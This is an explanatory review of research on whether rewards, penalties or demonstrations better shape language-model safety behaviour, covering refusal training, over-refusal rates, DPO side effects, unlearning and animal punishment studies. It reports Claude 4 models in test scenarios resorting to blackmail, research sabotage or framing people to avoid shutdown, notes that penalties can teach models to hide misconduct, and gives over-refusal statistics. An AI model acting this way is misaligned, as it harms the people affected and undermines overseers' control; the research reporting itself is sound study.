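The demonstrations made the model somewhat safer without causing any over-refusal. The reward made it much safer but also made it refuse more harmless requests, and adding the demonstrations removed most of those extra refusals. The difference in safety between the last two rows is within the margin of error.

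The zero for style in the second row is surprising because the demonstrations showed the ideal style, and 56.2% of the model's refusals followed it just after training on them. PPO with only the helpfulness reward then reduced this to zero, although the model remained about as safe as before. The second row therefore measures how much of the demonstrations' effect remains after another stage of training, which is a harder test than the one applied to the rule-based reward. That reward also reinforces good responses in addition to penalizing bad ones, so the comparison is not between demonstrations and penalties alone.

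### Too few examples of bad refusals

Mu and colleagues compared their method with a reward model trained on human rankings of responses. The first model trained with this reward model refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the human data had a refusal among the low-ranked responses, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model had learned to score refusals of harmless requests almost as highly as helpful answers.

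The researchers corrected this by replacing one of the poorer responses to each harmless prompt with a refusal. The retrained model no longer refused everything. In a human evaluation of the large models, it gave no unsafe answers but refused 15.3% of harmless requests. For the model trained with the rule-based reward, 2.7% of answers were unsafe, and it refused 3.0% of harmless requests.

The first model refused too much because the data contained too few penalties for refusing. When the researchers added the missing penalties, the model's behavior changed, which is good evidence that negative examples can reduce over-refusal. The safety data that caused the problem made up only 1% of the reward model's training data.

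How well penalties work also depends on the accuracy of the judge that assigns them. With the smallest language model as judge, the total reward was higher for a flawed response than for the ideal one in 33% of comparisons for harmless requests, but in only 5% for requests that called for a firm refusal. With the largest model as judge, these error rates fell to 1.5% and 0.3%. Models trained with larger judges refused fewer harmless requests.

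Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, from +1 for an ideal response to −1 for a harmful one. The resulting model gave safe responses 96.2% of the time and avoided refusing 90.3% of harmless requests. Multiplying all the weights by ten raised the first figure to 98.6% and lowered the second to 87.7%. Because this strengthened the rewards and penalties equally, it shows the effect of giving safety more weight relative to helpfulness, not a difference between rewards and penalties.

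### Training that weakened the refusals it was meant to strengthen

Preference optimization can make a model refuse harmful requests less often. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model only to widen the gap in probability between a chosen and a rejected answer, so both can become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and study which answers gain the lost probability.

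The first experiments trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, averaged over ten runs. Much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

This can happen because a token's logit depends on how well the token's parameters in the last layer match the network's internal representation of the text so far. Training on the pair moves that representation in the direction of "No" minus "Never". Whatever the two words share, including much of their negative meaning, cancels out.

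Suppose each word has two features, how negative and how plain it is. Let "No" be (1, 0.5), "Never" (1.5, −0.5) and "Yes" (−1, 0.5). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.5, 1), which points toward a plainer and less negative word. "Yes" matches this direction better than "No" does. The table shows what happens if the word features stay fixed and the representation moves one or two steps in that direction.

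| Word | Change in logit per step | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 85% | 74.8% | 53.4% |
| Never | −1.25 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Yes | +1 | 10% | 23.9% | 46.4% |

The gap between "No" and "Never" widens at every step, so the training loss improves even as the model becomes more likely to give the opposite answer. The probability goes to a word that happens to lie in the direction of the training update, whereas in the squeezing effect it goes to whichever output was already most likely.

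For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs will cause trouble:

$$\text{CHES}=H^+\!\cdot H^- - \|H^+\|^2$$

H⁺ is the sum of the network's internal representations over the tokens of the chosen answer, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is high when the network represents the two answers similarly. In tests on general preference data, training on high-scoring pairs made the chosen answers less likely, while training on low-scoring pairs made them more likely. How much wording the two answers shared did not predict the effect.

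The researchers then studied refusals in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests. Each model wrote two responses to each unsafe prompt. The researchers labeled a refusal as better than a harmful answer, and a reward model chose between two responses of the same kind. Although DPO on these pairs was meant only to make the models refuse, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

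The refusal rate fell mainly because both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Each of these pairs penalized one refusal and was supposed to reinforce the other, but the two were so similar that both became less likely. Pairs of two harmful answers also contributed, since training on either kind of pair alone lowered the refusal rate.

Adding an imitation term, which directly raises the probability of the chosen responses, prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which mostly contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer, worked better and raised refusal rates above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but when more were kept, the refusal rate fell again. Training on human-labeled responses from a variety of models also avoided the problem.

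Penalizing a response that is close to the right answer is probably useful if it is wrong in the way that matters, and harmful if it is only the second-best of two good responses. This would reconcile the advice to use clearly different pairs with the mathematics experiments of Di and colleagues, in which plausible mistakes were more useful than obvious ones. Those plausible mistakes still ended in a wrong answer, while most of the refusal pairs contrasted two good responses.

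### Perfect training scores, unchanged behavior

Preference training on refusals can also fail without doing any damage. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to make small Brazilian-Portuguese models refuse harmful requests with DPO. In the most informative attempt, each training pair contrasted a good refusal with a harmful answer the model itself had given. By the end, the model ranked almost all the training pairs correctly but refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests.

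This is possible because a refusal's gain in probability is spread over many tokens. The training scores imply that the log-probability of the chosen refusals rose by about 8.5, which makes a refusal nearly 5,000 times more likely. If the refusal has 50 tokens and the gain is spread evenly, each token becomes only about 19% more likely, so an opening word with a 1% probability rises to about 1.2%. The model still almost always begins with a helpful answer, and once it has begun one, it tends to continue. Menezes and colleagues similarly conclude that DPO's scores compare two finished texts, whereas behavior depends on the first token the model writes.

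The team then trained the model on demonstrations of refusals, and the final version refused 97.2% of 218 held-out harmful requests, compared with about 1–3% before this training. The comparison with DPO is uneven because the DPO attempt described above used an earlier generation of the model and a small set of pairs, while the demonstrations came from a separate dataset that the team revised three times. A stronger or longer round of DPO might have changed the first token too.

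### Who writes the refusal

The chosen response in a preference pair can also cause problems. In the *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of building safety pairs for a 1.9-billion-parameter model from Bilibili, a Chinese video platform. Both used the model's ordinary answer as the rejected response. The chosen response was either a refusal written by a person or one the model wrote when instructed to refuse.

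The model assigned very low probability to the human-written refusals. Training on them made it refuse too much and lose other abilities, while training on its own refusals taught it to decline unsafe requests without these side effects. The report gives no refusal rates, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Since the penalized response was the same in both cases, the side effects came from the rewarded half of the pair. Unlikely tokens get larger positive updates, so training a model to imitate unfamiliar wording changes its parameters more. Who wrote the text can matter, as well as whether the update rewards or penalizes it.

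These results also fit with those of Razin and colleagues. Their models wrote both responses in each pair too, but most pairs contained two refusals. Li and colleagues paired a refusal with the model's ordinary response, so usually only one of the two was a refusal.

### Over-refusal without penalties

Demonstrations alone, without penalties, can also make a model overcautious. An early version of the Brazilian model was trained on 1,539 refusals, 145 helpful answers to benign requests and 200 examples of general instructions. It refused all 16 harmful test requests and half of the 34 harmless ones.

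Menezes and colleagues then doubled the number of helpful examples, kept the refusals the same, and varied only the share of general instructions in the training mix. The model refused 11 of the 34 harmless requests when the share was 10%, 2 when it was 50%, and 4 when it was 60%. The rise at 60% could be noise, but the overall drop is large. The final version had a 48% share, and its over-refusal rate was 9.2% on a larger test of 184 requests.

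A similar problem appears in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Youliang Yuan and colleagues, 2024), which trains a model to stop and refuse at any point in a harmful response. The training examples include harmful text only as context. Training raises the probability of the refusal that follows and never lowers the probability of the harmful text itself.

With this method, Llama 3 70B refused 64.0% of harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python program, compared with 18.8% after training on ordinary refusal demonstrations. Adding 200 borderline examples to the new method lowered this rate to 18.0%, but raised the rate of harmful answers on deliberately difficult tests from 8.8% to 13.2%.

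The paper also includes a rare comparison of the two approaches on the same safety data. DPO, which penalizes the harmful responses, made the model safer in most tests, but the positive-only method did better in all of them. A model can therefore learn from bad responses without being penalized for them. This is useful evidence because it separates the effect of seeing bad responses from the effect of penalizing them. But the positive-only method trains the model to refuse at every position in the harmful text, whereas DPO learns from one comparison per pair, so the methods also differ in the number of training signals.

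### Safe-completions

In August 2025, OpenAI described a change to the safety training of its deployed models in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI had previously trained models to decide whether a request was harmful, then either help fully or refuse. This worked poorly for requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, especially in fields like biology, where a general explanation may be safe but detailed instructions may not be.

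The newer approach, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, rewards a response according to how helpful it is within the safety rules:

$$r=h\times s$$

Here h is the response's helpfulness and s is its safety, both between 0 and 1. A serious violation has a safety score of 0, so it gets no reward however helpful it is. A less serious violation gets partial credit. Helpfulness includes offering a safe alternative or explaining a refusal, so a response that does either can get more reward than a refusal alone.

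The reward is never negative, but it can still lead to penalties. The table gives invented scores for three possible responses to a request that is safe to answer only in general terms. The last column assumes that the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, as GRPO does.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
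| Bare refusal | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| General explanation | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | +0.4 |

Training makes both the dangerous answer and the bare refusal less likely. If this request had counted as harmful under the rules, the older approach would have rewarded the refusal.

Yuan and colleagues tested the change by training two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, which differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's safety rules compared the two models' responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model more helpful 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. The share of clearly unsafe responses was a third lower for the safe-completion model.

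Automated grading of about 9,000 prompts gave similar results. Safety improved on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses and stayed about the same on clearly benign or malicious ones, apart from a small decline on malicious requests for help with illicit acts. The model's unsafe responses tended to be less harmful. Helpfulness improved most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale, partly because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest possible score.

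In the same human evaluation, reviewers compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, an older model trained to refuse. They rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and preferred GPT-5 Thinking for helpfulness 56% to 32%. These two models differ in many other ways, so the matched pair is better evidence.

Even the matched pair doesn't show that positive numbers work better than negative ones, because the target changed along with the reward. A partial answer that counted as a mistake under the old rules could now be the best response. The demonstrations before reinforcement learning also changed, from two kinds of response (help or refuse) to three. The new reward also distinguishes minor from serious violations, which gives the model more information. Yuan and colleagues did not test subtracting 1 from every reward, which would make them all zero or negative while keeping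 the new target and the extra detail.

### Demonstrations that give reasons

Anthropic's work on Claude shows how much demonstrations can differ from one another. The company had found that Claude 4 models, acting as agents in fictional scenarios, sometimes did something seriously wrong to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested ways to prevent this in three such scenarios, where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

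The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 demonstrations in which an assistant in similar situations did not take the unethical option. This lowered the rate of misaligned choices only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses to the same kind of scenario with extra instructions, such as telling the assistant to think carefully about its role and to act openly within established rules, and removed those instructions before training. In these demonstrations the assistant made the same right choice but more often explained its ethical reasons, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

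Both cases used only positive updates, and the assistant behaved well in all the examples, so neither factor explains the difference. The number of examples doesn't explain it either, since Kutasov and colleagues got similar results after cutting every dataset to 8,000 examples. Much of the benefit therefore depended on what the demonstrations contained besides the right action. The researchers can't say exactly which part of the content mattered, because the instructions could also have changed the tone or quality of the responses.

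Another dataset supports their explanation. It consisted of conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Training on only 3 million tokens of these conversations brought the rate to around 1%, about the same as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test. The advice dataset also did better than those scenarios on a broader assessment of misaligned behavior. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate was 19%, barely better than without any of this training.

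These experiments compare one set of demonstrations with another. They are sometimes relevant to arguments for teaching by example instead of punishment, but they don't test penalties, because no model learned from penalized bad choices. Kutasov and colleagues mention that reinforcement learning on the same prompts had similar effects, but they give no figures and don't separate rewards from penalties. They also say that their methods can't replace good reinforcement learning.

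The results make it harder to generalize about demonstrations. In a comparison, the same penalties might have looked better than the first set of examples, which left the rate at 15%, but much worse than the second set.

### What a fair comparison would need

The design of the mathematics experiments would also work for refusals, but none of the refusal studies above used it. A team could sample several responses from the model to each harmful and harmless prompt, grade them, and compare positive-only, negative-only and combined training. The model would write all the responses, so authorship would not differ between the conditions.

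The team would also need to match the strength of training. DPO barely changed the Brazilian model in an early round of 24 steps, so a comparison at that point would have tested the amount of training more than the type. It would be better to train each version at several strengths and compare over-refusal at the same level of safety, because rewards and penalties can move the parameters by different amounts even over the same number of steps. With only one setting per method, it is impossible to tell whether DPO's scores of 0.952 and 0.866 in Wang and colleagues' experiment reflect a worse method than demonstrations or just a more cautious setting.

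The comparison also depends on how much effort goes into tuning each method. The Brazilian team revised its demonstrations over three rounds, and Anthropic's researchers tried many versions of theirs, so testing them against a single untuned round of penalties would favor demonstrations. A fair test would give each method the same number of attempts and choose the best version of each on separate prompts before the final evaluation. Even then, a low rate of harmful answers would not show whether training had removed the behavior or only suppressed it.

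## Does a penalty remove a behavior or only suppress it?

A model may stop giving an answer because training has erased what it needs to produce that answer, or because training has only made the answer unlikely for the training prompts. The two look the same in an ordinary test, but a suppressed behavior may return when someone rewords the prompt, edits the network or trains it further.

### Text the model saw only as something to avoid

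Penalties might even teach a model something it didn't know. Suppose a model stumbles on a flaw in a company's software and exploits it for a high reward. The company then adds the episode to the training data with the lowest possible reward. In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) asked whether the model could memorize the flaw from this training and later use it elsewhere.

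Roger tested the idea with random passwords, which a model can't know unless the training data reveal them. Each password had 16 tokens drawn from a set of 26. The model was the small Pythia-160M, and training had three phases:

1. The model learned to write random passwords after the word "regular", with each of the 26 tokens about equally likely.
2. DPO trained it to prefer random passwords to 2,560 particular ones, again after "regular", until those became extremely unlikely.
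3. The model learned to write 95% of the penalized passwords after the word "reverse", while the DPO training continued.

Roger tested the model on the remaining 5%, or 128 passwords, which training never rewarded it for writing after either word. Over eight runs, their tokens became on average 13% more likely than chance after "reverse", with a probability of about 4.3% each instead of 3.8%. A whole password became about seven times as likely, but the chance of the model writing it was still below one in 10²¹. Roger measured probabilities, and none of these passwords would realistically have appeared in the model's output.

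The effect is too consistent to be luck, but it didn't last. Roger measured it at the point in phase 3 where the held-out passwords were most likely. Random passwords measured the same way stayed slightly below chance, so choosing the peak doesn't explain the result.

The effect also depended on several conditions. It disappeared without the two cue words, or if Roger didn't freeze the second half of the network during phase 2. Freezing forced the network to store the passwords in its earlier layers, where the later layers could still use them for something else. The held-out passwords had to make up less than a quarter of the penalized ones, and only some Pythia models showed the effect. The experiment shows that such a leak is possible, but it doesn't show that leaks are common. Roger expects freezing to matter less in much larger networks.

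### Why avoiding a text requires representing it

Before phase 2, all passwords are equally likely. To make one less likely than the rest, the network has to recognize its opening tokens and lower the logit of the next token. Its parameters must therefore encode what that next token is, which is the same information the network would need to write the password. Phase 3 trains the network to raise that logit instead of lowering it after the word "reverse", and some of this carries over to passwords it never practiced.

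Penalizing one of 1,000 possible answers gives a model almost no information about which answer is right, but it fully identifies one that is wrong. Each of Roger's passwords contains about 75 bits of information, and the model receives all of that information whether training rewards or penalizes the password. Roger points out that a user who can see the logits could extract a penalized text by looking for unusually low values.

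The worry applies mainly to text that contains something new to the model. Roger distinguishes it from jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) because jailbreaks usually bring out things the model could already do before the penalties. Representing bad answers can also be useful. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that models trained on negative examples were much better at telling correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

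Readers raised few objections to *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger's blog post on the experiment. One pointed out that the training that made 95% of the passwords more likely also made the rest more likely, as in earlier work where models used facts from documents they had never practiced using. This limits what we can conclude about penalties, because the model learned the passwords through penalties but needed positive training to produce them. Another reader suggested that the model learns which things to avoid as a group, so the whole group becomes easier to call up. Roger declined to bet on a specific mechanism when asked how the network does this.

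### Inside a network trained against toxic text

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for what DPO training changed inside GPT-2 medium, an older language model with 24 layers, each containing 4,096 neurons of the kind they studied. Each of these neurons has a key, which determines what activates it, and a value, which it adds to the network's internal representation of the text when active. Lee and colleagues found neurons whose values made insults and swear words more likely. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences, and tested it on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

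| GPT-2 medium | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.453 |
| After DPO | 0.208 |
| After DPO, with seven keys multiplied by ten | 0.458 |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) barely changed any parameter, and it left in place the output weights through which some neurons promote toxic text. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to an offset that kept the model's internal representation out of the region where those neurons activate. Multiplying the input weights of seven of these neurons by ten enlarged that region. This restored toxicity to its original level without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

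In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) agree that the ability remains but dispute where the change happens. In GPT-2 medium and three newer models, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity levels and changed nothing else. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons, including some that work against toxic text. About half the neurons shifted slightly toward toxicity, but the shifts away from it were larger in total.

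These findings are compatible. Scaling up seven neurons tenfold shows that the network can still produce toxic text, but it doesn't show that DPO worked mainly by suppressing those seven. *MetaSteer* (2026) also treats DPO as adding roughly the same vector to the internal representation regardless of the prompt, which is close to Lee and colleagues' offset.

Neither toxicity study isolates the effect of penalties, because DPO also rewards the harmless continuation. Both teams suspect that the changes are small because DPO keeps the model close to its starting point, which would limit the changes from rewards too. Other methods may work differently. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared six methods in three models. DPO often made preferences harder to read from the internal representations, GRPO tended to make them easier to read, and PPO left the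 representations largely unchanged.

### Penalizing, filtering or labelling bad text

If a penalty leaves so much in place, it may be better to act before the model learns the behavior. Korbak, Shi and colleagues tried this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to imitate large amounts of text. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens each. In three separate tasks, the unwanted text was offensive language, personal information, and Python code that broke a style guide. Software scored every sentence or line of code.

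Filtering removed the documents with the worst scores from the training data. Labelling trained the model to imitate everything, but with a "good" or "bad" marker before each passage, and the researchers put the "good" marker first when they used the model. Penalizing trained the model to imitate good passages and applied negative updates on bad ones.

| Method | Reduction in unwanted text | Cost to general ability |
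|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Best on offensive language and personal information | Small, but larger for code |
| Filtering | Best on code style, strong on the others | Largest of all methods on personal information and code style, judged by similarity to GPT-3 |
| Penalizing | Large on offensive language, slight on the others | Varied by task, with the lowest scores on programming problems |

Labelling gave the best balance, filtering was a strong second, and penalizing was unreliable. Two other methods, which gave extra weight to better passages, did little to reduce unwanted text. When another language model searched for prompts that would bring out bad text, the penalized model was the most resistant to producing offensive language but the least resistant to producing personal information.

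Runaway penalties are probably not the reason. Korbak and colleagues maximized log(1 − π) for each token of a bad passage, where π is the token's probability. This lowers the token's logit in proportion to π, so the reduction shrinks as the token becomes less likely. Personal information consists largely of names and digits that also appear in harmless text, so penalizing single tokens may work poorly on it, but the experiment doesn't test this.

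Labelling doesn't remove the behavior either. The model learns to write bad text after the "bad" marker, so it keeps the ability by design and is safe only while the developer controls the marker. Of the three methods, only filtering stops the model from learning anything from the bad documents.

Starting the labelling early also helped. On personal information, the score for unwanted text was 0.0013 with labelling throughout training, 0.0018 with labelling in only the second half, and 0.0023 with labelling in only the last tenth. The search for harmful prompts took ten rounds to extract as much personal information from the model trained with labels throughout as it extracted in one round from a model that had labels only late in training. The method was the same in each case, so a behavior a model has already learned seems harder to correct, whatever the sign of the update.

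### Unlearning with bounded penalties

Machine unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain text, perhaps because that text is private or dangerous. Retraining from scratch without the text would work but usually takes too much computation. The simplest alternative, gradient ascent, penalizes the text directly. Like other penalties on stored text, it has no natural stopping point, and the model soon produces gibberish.

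Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proposed a bounded version (NPO), which is DPO without the chosen answer. Its update is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by

$$W=\frac{2\,\pi(y)^\beta}{\pi(y)^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^\beta}$$

where π_ref is the model before unlearning and β controls how soon the penalty fades. W starts at 1. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.24 once the text's log-probability has dropped by 20, and to 0.01 after a drop of 50. Zhang and colleagues prove for a simple classifier that gradient ascent moves the parameters a distance proportional to the number of steps, while under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number.

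They tested both on Llama 2 7B, which had first learned invented biographies of 200 authors. The goal was to make the model forget some of these authors and match a model that had never seen them. When it had to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO came close enough to pass a statistical test. At 10%, only NPO combined with further training on the remaining authors passed while largely preserving the model's other abilities.

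Even a bounded penalty can make a text less likely than it would be in a model that never saw it, because such a model has no particular tendency to avoid the text. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared gradient ascent and NPO with methods that steer the model back toward its earlier probabilities for the text. At the same level of forgetting, the penalized models ended up about twice as far as the steered models from a model retrained without the text. The penalized models also gave the text a much lower probability than the retrained model did.

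### Getting the knowledge back

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested for removal more directly. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, and then retrained it on four fifths of them. The retraining couldn't teach the model the remaining fifth, so if it could again answer questions about those facts, the knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

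Deeb and Roger used gradient ascent to make a model unlearn facts it had learned in pretraining, with a second term to protect its other knowledge. When they retrained the model on some of those facts, its accuracy on the rest returned to at least 88% of the original model's. Two other unlearning methods were no better at removing the facts. Accuracy often recovered even when Deeb and Roger dropped the protective term and let the unlearning damage the model's other abilities.

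The result was different for invented birthdays that the model had learned in a short round of extra training. After gradient ascent and retraining, accuracy on the remaining birthdays was less than 35% of the original model's. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays scored up to 31% after the same retraining, so little usable knowledge was left. Penalties can therefore sometimes remove recently learned facts, or at least hide them from this test. Zhang and colleagues' model had also learned its biographies recently, so their results may overstate how thoroughly unlearning would remove knowledge from pretraining. Deeb and Roger didn't test NPO.

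But recently learned facts can come back too. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) used the same collection of invented biographies and retrained models on harmless text after unlearning with gradient ascent or NPO. With both methods, text with similar sentence structure brought back the forgotten keywords more readily than text on the same topic. In one case, after 50 steps of gradient ascent had suppressed the keywords, a few steps of training on similarly structured sentences restored them, while many steps on text about the same topic did not.

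Evidence is mixed on whether training on unrelated data restores suppressed behavior. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that such training almost completely restored performance after two unlearning methods, and that rephrasing questions could raise accuracy more than tenfold. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a secret suppressed by editing the parameters stayed suppressed through 50 steps of training that didn't involve it, but returned within three steps of training on the secret itself. Punished behavior in animals can return once the punishment stops, but a suppressed output in a network with fixed parameters needs a new prompt or another intervention to return.

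Researchers can't remove a suppressed behavior by penalizing the traces that remain. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) describes a measure of how accessible forgotten knowledge is inside a model, which helps predict how much will return after retraining. Training a model to lower this measure did lower it, but more knowledge then returned. Penalizing visible signs of misconduct can similarly teach a model to hide them while the misconduct continues.

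### Whether positive-only training does better

Demonstrations can leave an old behavior as intact as a penalty does. Suppose a model gives an old answer 90% of the time, a new answer 1% and other answers 9%. If training raises only the new answer's logit, it must raise it by 9.2 to bring that answer to 99%. The old answer drops to 0.9%, but it is still ten times as likely as all the other answers combined. Lowering the old answer's logit by 9.2 instead would reduce that answer's probability to 0.09%. In both cases, reversing that one shift restores the original behavior.

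Deeb and Roger also tested a positive-only method, which trained the model to imitate wrong answers to the questions it was supposed to forget. This method lowered accuracy less than gradient ascent did. As with gradient ascent, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts from pretraining but less than 35% on the invented birthdays. In this comparison, the source of the knowledge affected recovery more than the sign of the update did.

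Zhang and colleagues also trained the model on demonstrations of answering "I don't know". The model then tended to give that answer to common-sense questions too, much as models trained on refusal demonstrations can start to refuse harmless requests.

Longer training may eventually remove a behavior that short training only suppresses. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks learned an artificial grammar and were then trained on a version with some rules deleted. They soon stopped using the deleted rules, but their internal representations of those rules faded much more slowly. Before the representations had faded, the networks relearned most of the deleted rules much faster than a new network could learn them. Afterward, that advantage was almost entirely gone.

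Another option is to train a new network, starting from random parameters, to imitate the suppressed model. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that this makes unlearning harder to reverse. The new network learns from the old one's outputs and doesn't inherit its parameters, so knowledge that never affects those outputs has no obvious way to reach it. The method uses only positive updates, but it takes a lot of compute because the new network trains for as many steps as the original did in pretraining.

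## Laboratory experiments on punishment and reinforcement in animals and people

Long before language models existed, psychologists debated whether punishment removes a behavior or only suppresses it. Their experiments are in one respect harder to interpret than those on neural networks, because a rat that gets a shock after pressing a lever may learn that pressing causes shocks, that the cage is dangerous, or that food is no longer coming, and any of these would make it press less.

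### The law of effect and its revision

Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist who timed how quickly cats escaped from puzzle boxes, set out the law of effect in 1911. Under this law, an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. Stronger satisfaction or discomfort has a stronger effect. The REINFORCE update has the same symmetry, since an advantage of −1 changes the logits by as much as an advantage of +1, but in the opposite direction.

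In 1932, Thorndike gave up the half of his law of effect that said punishment weakens habits. He had asked people to pick the meaning of unfamiliar words from five options and told them "right" or "wrong" after each choice. They often repeated choices he had called right, but calling a choice wrong did little to stop them repeating it. He concluded that when punishment works, it works indirectly, by getting the learner to try something else, which may then earn a reward.

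This was a weak test. A person who has learned nothing would repeat the same one of five options about 20% of the time, so "right" can raise that figure by 80 percentage points, but "wrong" can lower it by only 20. Even a learner that adjusts equally to both would therefore seem to learn more from "right". For example, if a softmax policy starts with five equally likely options and the step size is 1, a reward raises the chosen option from 20% to about 40%, while an equal penalty lowers it to about 8%. People also tend to repeat their guesses without any feedback, which hides some of the effect of "wrong". And hearing the word "wrong" is much milder than an electric shock.

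In an experiment published in 1938, Skinner stopped giving food to two small groups of rats that had learned to press a lever. For the first ten minutes, the lever also slapped the paws of the rats in one group. Those rats pressed much less at first but caught up once the slapping stopped, and after two days both groups had pressed about the same number of times. William Estes got a similar result with electric shock in 1944. *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment* (Shahan, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) recounts that adding shock made responding stop sooner when food was no longer available, but responding increased again when the shocks ended. This helped establish the view that punishment has only indirect and temporary effects.

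Nathan Azrin and William Holz suggested another explanation in 1966. Food had stopped before the shocks started, so the rats could learn that a shock meant no food. When the shocks ended, so did that signal, and the rats had some reason to press again. Azrin and Holz had already shown that such signals can reverse the usual effect of punishment. They gave pigeons shocks only during periods when pecking also produced food, and the pigeons later pecked more when the shocks came.

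The signal probably doesn't explain all of the suppression, because Shahan and colleagues attributed most of the suppression in their own experiments to the unpleasantness of the shock. In any case, a temporary effect isn't good evidence of an asymmetry between punishment and reinforcement. Epstein (1985), in *Positive Side Effects of Reinforcement*, points out that a single reinforcer also raises responding only temporarily, and that severe or prolonged punishment can have lasting effects.

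### What makes suppression last

Azrin and Holz concluded that the effects of punishment depend mainly on how the experimenter delivers it. Punishment suppresses a response more when it is intense, when it follows the response immediately, and when it follows every response instead of only some. Once punishment stops, however, a response that was punished every time returns faster than one that was punished occasionally. Moderate punishment also works much better if the animal has another way to get the same food.

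Solomon (1964) says that an experimenter can produce temporary suppression with complete recovery, partial suppression that never fully lifts, or complete suppression with no recovery, just by varying the strength of the shock. Skinner's slap and a severe shock are therefore at different points on one scale of intensity. Church (1963) adds in a review that a punisher must reach a certain intensity to have any effect. In *Fixed-interval punishment*, Appel (1968) found that stronger and more frequent shocks reduced rats' bar-pressing for milk faster and further.

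In *Effects of repeated exposure to escalating versus constant punishment intensity*, Fontes and colleagues (2022) found that a constant, moderate shock suppressed a response faster than a shock that started weak and grew stronger. *Random interval schedule of reinforcement influences punishment resistance for cocaine in rats* found that sensitivity to punishment depended on whether the drug became available after a random number of presses or after a random length of time.

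Most of these experiments compare punishment with no punishment. For the question of whether punished behavior is especially likely to come back, the better comparison is with extinction, in which the experimenter simply stops rewarding the response. Broomer and Bouton (2022), in *A comparison of renewal, spontaneous recovery, and reacquisition after punishment and extinction*, made this comparison with 32 rats. All of them learned to press a lever for food in one chamber. They then spent four days in a second chamber with a different smell, floor and pattern on the walls, where the researchers treated them in one of three ways:

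- Twelve rats still got food for pressing, but a press also produced a half-second shock about every 90 seconds.
- Eight got neither food nor shocks.
- Twelve "yoked" rats got food for pressing, and also got a shock whenever a partner in the punished group did, whatever they were doing at the time.

Rats in both the punishment and extinction groups nearly stopped pressing. Extinction worked faster on the first day, but punishment suppressed pressing more later. When the researchers tested the rats in both chambers without food or shocks, the two groups resumed pressing to a similar degree in the original chamber. In a separate experiment, punished and extinguished responses also recovered similarly after a week's break, so neither punishment nor withholding the reward had erased the habit.

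When pressing produced food again, the extinguished rats soon returned to pressing quickly, but the punished rats did not. Broomer and Bouton had predicted this because the punished rats had learned to hold back while food was available, so getting food didn't change the situation for them as it did for the extinguished rats.

The closest equivalent to recovery in a language model is the return of a suppressed answer when someone rewords the prompt. Such answers also return after training that uses only demonstrations, so recovery is weak evidence against punishment in particular, in both animals and networks.

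### Does punishment subtract value or strengthen the alternatives?

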